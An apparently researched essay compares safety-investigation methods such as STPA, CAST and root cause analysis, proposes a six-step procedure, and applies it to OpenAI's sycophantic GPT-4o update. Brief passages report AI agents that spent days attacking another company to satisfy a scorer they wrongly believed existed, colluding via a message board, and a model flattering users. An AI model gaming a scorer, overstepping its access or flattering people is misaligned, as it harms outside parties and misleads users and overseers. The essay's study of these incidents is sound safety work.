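Systems-theoretic analysis starts from the organisation around a model. Its two main methods build on Leveson's idea of safety as control. Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards before an accident and CAST, one of the eight methods applied to the Tempe crash, to investigate afterwards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists earlier uses of CAST on the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 2008 financial crisis. It also suggests that a company could reuse its STPA diagrams to start an investigation quickly. However, anything left out of the diagrams would probably be missing from the investigation too.

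An STPA analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then looks for control actions that could be unsafe and works out how they might come about. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts these steps to AI in three case studies. Its version allows for losses of privacy or creativity as well as of life, and for parts of a system that change roles. One case is a system that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. Officially it only advises, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on every warning, the software in effect controls the doctors.

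This approach corrects the habit of examining a model in isolation. A control diagram of the invented hospital would have no arrow for reports of wrong answers going from the wards back to the managers, so the analyst would have a reason to ask about the missing feedback.

But much of what an STPA analysis finds depends on which losses the analyst lists at the start. Rismani and colleagues list patient privacy among the losses for the sepsis system but not for an automated insulin system, although that also handles patients' medical information. Because STPA analysts trace hazards to the listed losses, an analyst studying the insulin system has little reason to look for a data leak. The researchers acknowledge that choosing losses and boundaries is a matter of interpretation.

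Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply STPA to the danger that people lose control of AI. They set aside alignment and whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, and they have not yet fully covered systems with several agents. These limits are reasonable for one project, but an investigator who used their analysis on the Hugging Face break-in would get little help with why the agents cheated or how they cooperated.

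The evidence consists of demonstrations. *From Silos to Systems* presents three case studies, all carried out by its lead author, who checked the results with experts and against published research. Preparation ranged from one meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system to eight months of regular meetings for the insulin system, so access as well as method may have shaped the findings. Barrett and colleagues worked through one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. Neither project had a second team repeat the work to see whether it would draw the same diagram.

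### The rejection of risk "from AI"

Kroll and colleagues want a more thorough change. They think AI developers have yet to learn six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

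They explicitly reject risk "from AI" as a category because they think it distracts from how software, people, companies and incentives interact in a particular setting. On this view, a better-aligned model is an improved component of a larger system. It may be necessary for safety, but an organisation that ignores its own test results can still cause harm with it.

The Tempe crash and the PocketOS deletion support these proposals, because Uber's staffing and the design of Railway's endpoint contributed to the harm along with the software.

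But rejecting the category also determines in advance what an investigator can find. Almost any large company has tight deadlines and unwelcome news, so an investigator who looks for those conditions after an accident will usually find them. The six lessons come from organisations that had disasters. Without a comparison with organisations that rushed just as much but had no disasters, nobody can tell how much a rushed culture raises the risk.

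The Hugging Face break-in is harder for this view to explain. Poor escalation helps to explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue, but not why agents spent days attacking another company to satisfy a scorer they wrongly believed existed. Kroll and his co-authors could reply that they count trained models as part of the system, and that the message board is a clear example of harmful interaction. That reply accounts for the agents' cooperation, but it is less convincing about their readiness to cheat, which OpenAI plans to reduce partly by changing how it trains its models. An investigator who had ruled out risk "from AI" might have treated that readiness as a side issue.

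### Whether systemic methods spread responsibility thin

When an AcciMap connects 39 decisions, actions and events to one death, responsibility can seem so widely shared that nobody was responsible. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records of what groups of AI agents do, raises a related problem with CAST, which is designed to explain why and how an accident happened and leaves out who was to blame. Courts, insurers and regulators also need to know who contributed and how much.

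Kroll and his co-authors agree in their sixth lesson that diffuse accountability is dangerous. They recommend spreading safety work widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control. Their examples include the operator in the Tempe crash.

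A good control diagram can make responsibility more specific. In STPA, a complete description of an unsafe action includes who acted or failed to act, what the action was, under what conditions it was unsafe, and which hazard it led to. For Uber, an entry might read: "Supervisors rarely checked the recordings of operators who worked alone, so inattentive operators stayed on the road." Unlike "human error", this description identifies people with the authority to change something.

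Still, a diagram of this kind does not show how one person's share compares with another's or set a standard for negligence. *AUDITA* would use the same certified record for learning and for deciding liability. This might work for machine logs, which record the same events whether or not an agent's operator feels threatened. It would be riskier for interviews, because people who expect their words to reach a court may say less. The bar on using NTSB reports in civil suits removes one reason for witnesses to hold back.

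### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals have already tried importing an investigation method from other industries. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American health care organisations and programmes, has required root cause analysis of serious incidents since 1995. Investigators using this method are supposed to look past individual mistakes to problems in the system.

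The remedies have often fallen short of that aim. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg and colleagues (2016) found that root cause analyses most often led to training and the reinforcement of existing policy, and rarely to thorough redesign. Training and reinforcement depend on people remembering what they have been told. If the invented hospital trains its nurses to check the chatbot's doses, it will have to repeat the training whenever new nurses arrive, and a tired nurse may still forget to check.

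The hospital teams may have understood the deeper causes but lacked the money or authority to change them, as many of the Swedish investigators did, so this does not prove that root cause analysis produces weak remedies. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016) partly blame the way health services adopted the method, copying it widely without adapting it to health care or paying enough attention to what had made it work elsewhere. AI companies could make the same mistake when they adopt CAST or blameless postmortems.

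The name "root cause analysis" can mislead. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, found that over 80% of the literature treated root cause analysis as the dominant approach. But one study it covers reports that mental health investigators rarely find a root cause, and argues that the method is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

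In *The problem with incident reporting*, Carl Macrae argues that health services spent 15 years building online forms, classification schemes and analytical tools but neglected the investigation and improvement that should follow: "we collect too much and do too little". His warning also applies to people who build AI incident databases, where new taxonomies appear more often than detailed investigations.

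*Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care in England and Wales. The group agreed that more reports would not be a solution in themselves. It saw more promise in targeted reporting, and had developed a method for learning from written accounts. The two sides differ mainly over how much a health service can learn from reports it already has.

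### A procedure in six steps

An investigator could combine the more promising parts of these proposals. The table separates steps that researchers have tested from those that come from other fields or are supported only by argument.

| Step | What the investigator does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative before labels | Writes down the events in order before choosing any categories | Borrowed from public health |
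| A second framework chosen to disagree | Repeats the analysis with a framework that covers what the first leaves out | Only argued for |
| Independent coding | Has two people label the case without seeing each other's answers | Tested as a way to measure agreement |
| Comparison with uneventful cases | Looks for the same conditions where no harm followed | Borrowed from epidemiology |
| A stated stopping rule | Records why the search for causes ended where it did | Only argued for |
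| Remedies judged separately | Compares repairs by the future harm each would prevent | Borrowed from health care and engineering |

*Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* describes the first step as defining the "story arc", including the moments when events could have gone differently. Those moments matter because a story that leaves them out strengthens hindsight bias. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program* explains that users of a fishbone diagram, which sorts causes along the "bones" of a fish, instead choose the categories first and then ask why until they have filled them.

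The choice of a second framework depends on the first. Someone who began with the agent's errors could follow with a control diagram of the company, while someone who began with management could turn to the agent's reasoning and training. For the Tempe crash, the EAST and AcciMap analyses together supported better remedies than AcciMap alone, but that is one example and the same team did both. A second analysis can also become a formality. Kroll et al. cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect if the dissent was not authentic, so the second analysis should go to someone who takes its framework seriously and has access to all the evidence.

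Independent coding has the most evidence behind it, but only for measuring agreement, and nobody has shown that it leads to better repairs. It can also limit the influence of whoever speaks first. In *Evaluation of Pre-Analytical Performance Using IFCC Quality Indicators*, five members of a hospital panel each listed possible causes of spoiled laboratory samples before any discussion. But they worked under five fixed headings, so they could have agreed and still missed a cause that fitted none of the headings.

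SORT offers one way to compare incidents with uneventful cases, because it counts both harmful and harmless use. Someone investigating a single incident could make a simpler comparison, such as checking how many earlier alerts staff had ignored without harm.

A stopping rule can be one sentence. Railway might have written, "We stopped at the missing delay because we could fix it this week and had no access to the agent's training." Readers would then know that Railway had stopped there for convenience and that other causes remained to be found.

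For the last step, *How to perform a root cause analysis* recommends ranking remedies by strength in an "action hierarchy" and planning how to measure whether they worked. A change that makes an error impossible ranks above one that asks people to be careful. The ranking is a rule of thumb, so measurement is still necessary.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and none of its steps reliably removes hindsight bias, which on average has resisted attempts at correction. To test the procedure fairly, researchers could give 20 teams the same incident file and have half follow the six steps while the other half work as usual. Experts who did not know which teams had used the procedure could then rate the proposed repairs. Until then, it makes sense to keep the full procedure for serious incidents. Writing the events down first and stating a stopping rule take so little effort that they are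 worth doing for small incidents too.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company later described the updated model as "overly flattering or agreeable", a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In postmortem passages quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, OpenAI suggested that the fault came from attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Its explanation that these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but might have tipped the model into sycophancy in combination is already more careful than naming a root cause.

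Ezell and his co-authors use the case to illustrate a system factor. On that reading, the fault lay in training, so the natural remedy is to train the model differently. Applying the six steps leaves this explanation in place but changes several conclusions drawn from it.

An investigator who wrote the narrative before assigning any labels would list the release as a separate event on the timeline. They would record when OpenAI tested each change, when it tested them together, what the results were, and who approved the update. These details are needed because training can explain why the model flattered people, but cannot by itself explain why OpenAI released it.

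A control diagram makes the second question more specific by treating the person who approves an update as a controller who needs accurate feedback about the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones. If OpenAI relied on users' reactions both to train the model and to judge whether it was ready, this bias could have affected both steps, and a more flattering model would have appeared to perform better. The remedy would then have to include a test that does not depend on users' approval.

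Independent coding would probably show that the label is ambiguous. The factor list has an entry under "feedback" for an undesirable goal, such as maximising human approval, and another under "learning methods" for reinforcing the wrong behaviour, and two careful coders could choose differently between them. Anyone counting causes across incidents should therefore treat the two entries as one or record the disagreement.

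The claim about combination is one that OpenAI could test. With three changes there are eight possible versions of the model: one with none of them, three with one, three with two, and one with all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model flatters people in 10% of its answers and that each change alone raises this to 11%. If the effects simply added up, all three together would give

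10% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 13%

If the full update gave 30%, 17 of those points would come from the combination of changes, and OpenAI's explanation would look right. If the feedback change alone gave 29%, the explanation would be wrong and the company could concentrate on that change. Training eight versions of a large model is expensive, but smaller models might give a useful indication.

Earlier updates serve as the uneventful cases. If OpenAI had used similar feedback in several of them without any rise in flattery, feedback alone would be a poor explanation. An investigator would first need to choose a measure of flattery, such as the number of conversations per week in which the model praised a plan that independent readers considered harmful. Otherwise, a rise in complaints after the news coverage could be mistaken for a rise in flattery.

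The stopping rule also affects who has to act. If an investigation ends with the training data, the people who train models have to make changes. If it continues to the approval of the update, managers may have to change who can block a release. An investigator who goes further and examines the commercial value of a chatbot that people enjoy might have recommendations for regulators, though the evidence would be harder to get.

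The last step compares possible remedies for this update and for faults nobody has seen yet. The entries are judgements because no one has measured these effects.

| Remedy | Effect on this update | Effect on other unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Give users' ratings less weight in training | Might have prevented the flattery | Helps only with behaviour that users reward |
| Test the complete update for flattery | Would probably have revealed it | Little |
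| Release updates to a small group first | Would have limited the harm | Helps if users notice the behaviour and complain |
| Let experienced testers block a release | Would have helped if they noticed the flattery | Helps with anything they notice |

The training explanation by itself favours the first remedy. A gradual release and a veto for testers become more attractive when the aim is also to catch other faults in future, because neither requires OpenAI to know in advance what will go wrong. A gradual release is weakest against flattery, since some users will enjoy it and not report it, so OpenAI would still need the specific test for flattery.
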